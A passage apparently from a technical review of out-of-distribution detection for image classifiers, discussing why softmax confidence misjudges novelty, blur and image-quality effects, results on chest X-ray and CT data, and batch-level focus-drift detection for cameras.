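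The paper's main objection is that these scores don't measure novelty. Softmax confidence reflects how strongly the classifier favors one familiar label over the others. A classifier trained only on cars and trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence, yet give low confidence to a familiar photograph that shows two known objects. In the paper's tests, logit-based detectors separated such photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Blur can also lower confidence on a familiar image, for instance by obscuring a dog's breed, even though the image still shows a dog.

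Training a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images can make it less accurate on images whose appearance has changed. On CIFAR-10, this training cut a classifier's accuracy on such images by more than 10%. SVD-RND avoids this loss of accuracy because its predictor is separate from the classifier, but it can still reject images that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

Separate scores for content and image quality would handle all three cases better than a single threshold. The out-of-focus dog would pass on content, and would fail on quality only if the blur made mistakes likely. The scan would pass on content but fail on quality. The street number would fail on content no matter how sharp it was.

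### Medical images and cameras

The closest evidence from medicine concerns changes of hospital and equipment. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one Spanish image bank. The detector had to accept those X-rays and chest X-rays from two other sources, but reject CT scans and X-rays of bones. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.113 on the CT scans, which means a CT scan looked more novel than a chest X-ray in only about one random pair in nine. Its AUROC on the bone X-rays was 0.321. SEM reached 0.995 on the CT scans and 0.950 on the bone X-rays.

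The softmax result is a severe inversion in a classifier-based detector, so these detectors can have the problem too. Its cause is unclear, because the AUROC pools chest X-rays from all three sources and the images differ in much more than sharpness. A direct test would be to blur the chest X-rays in steps and record the diagnosis and novelty score at each step.

For cameras, *KS(conf)* is a practical alternative to judging images one by one. It compares the confidence values from a batch of images with the distribution expected under normal conditions. It reliably detected simulated loss of focus across different classifiers. The method would suit a fixed camera that slowly drifts out of focus, because every image in the batch shares the fault.

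A car that drives into fog or glare needs a warning much sooner, possibly from a single frame. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some feature-based detectors accept plain black, white or grey images every time, which is a concern because a broken or covered camera can produce such images.
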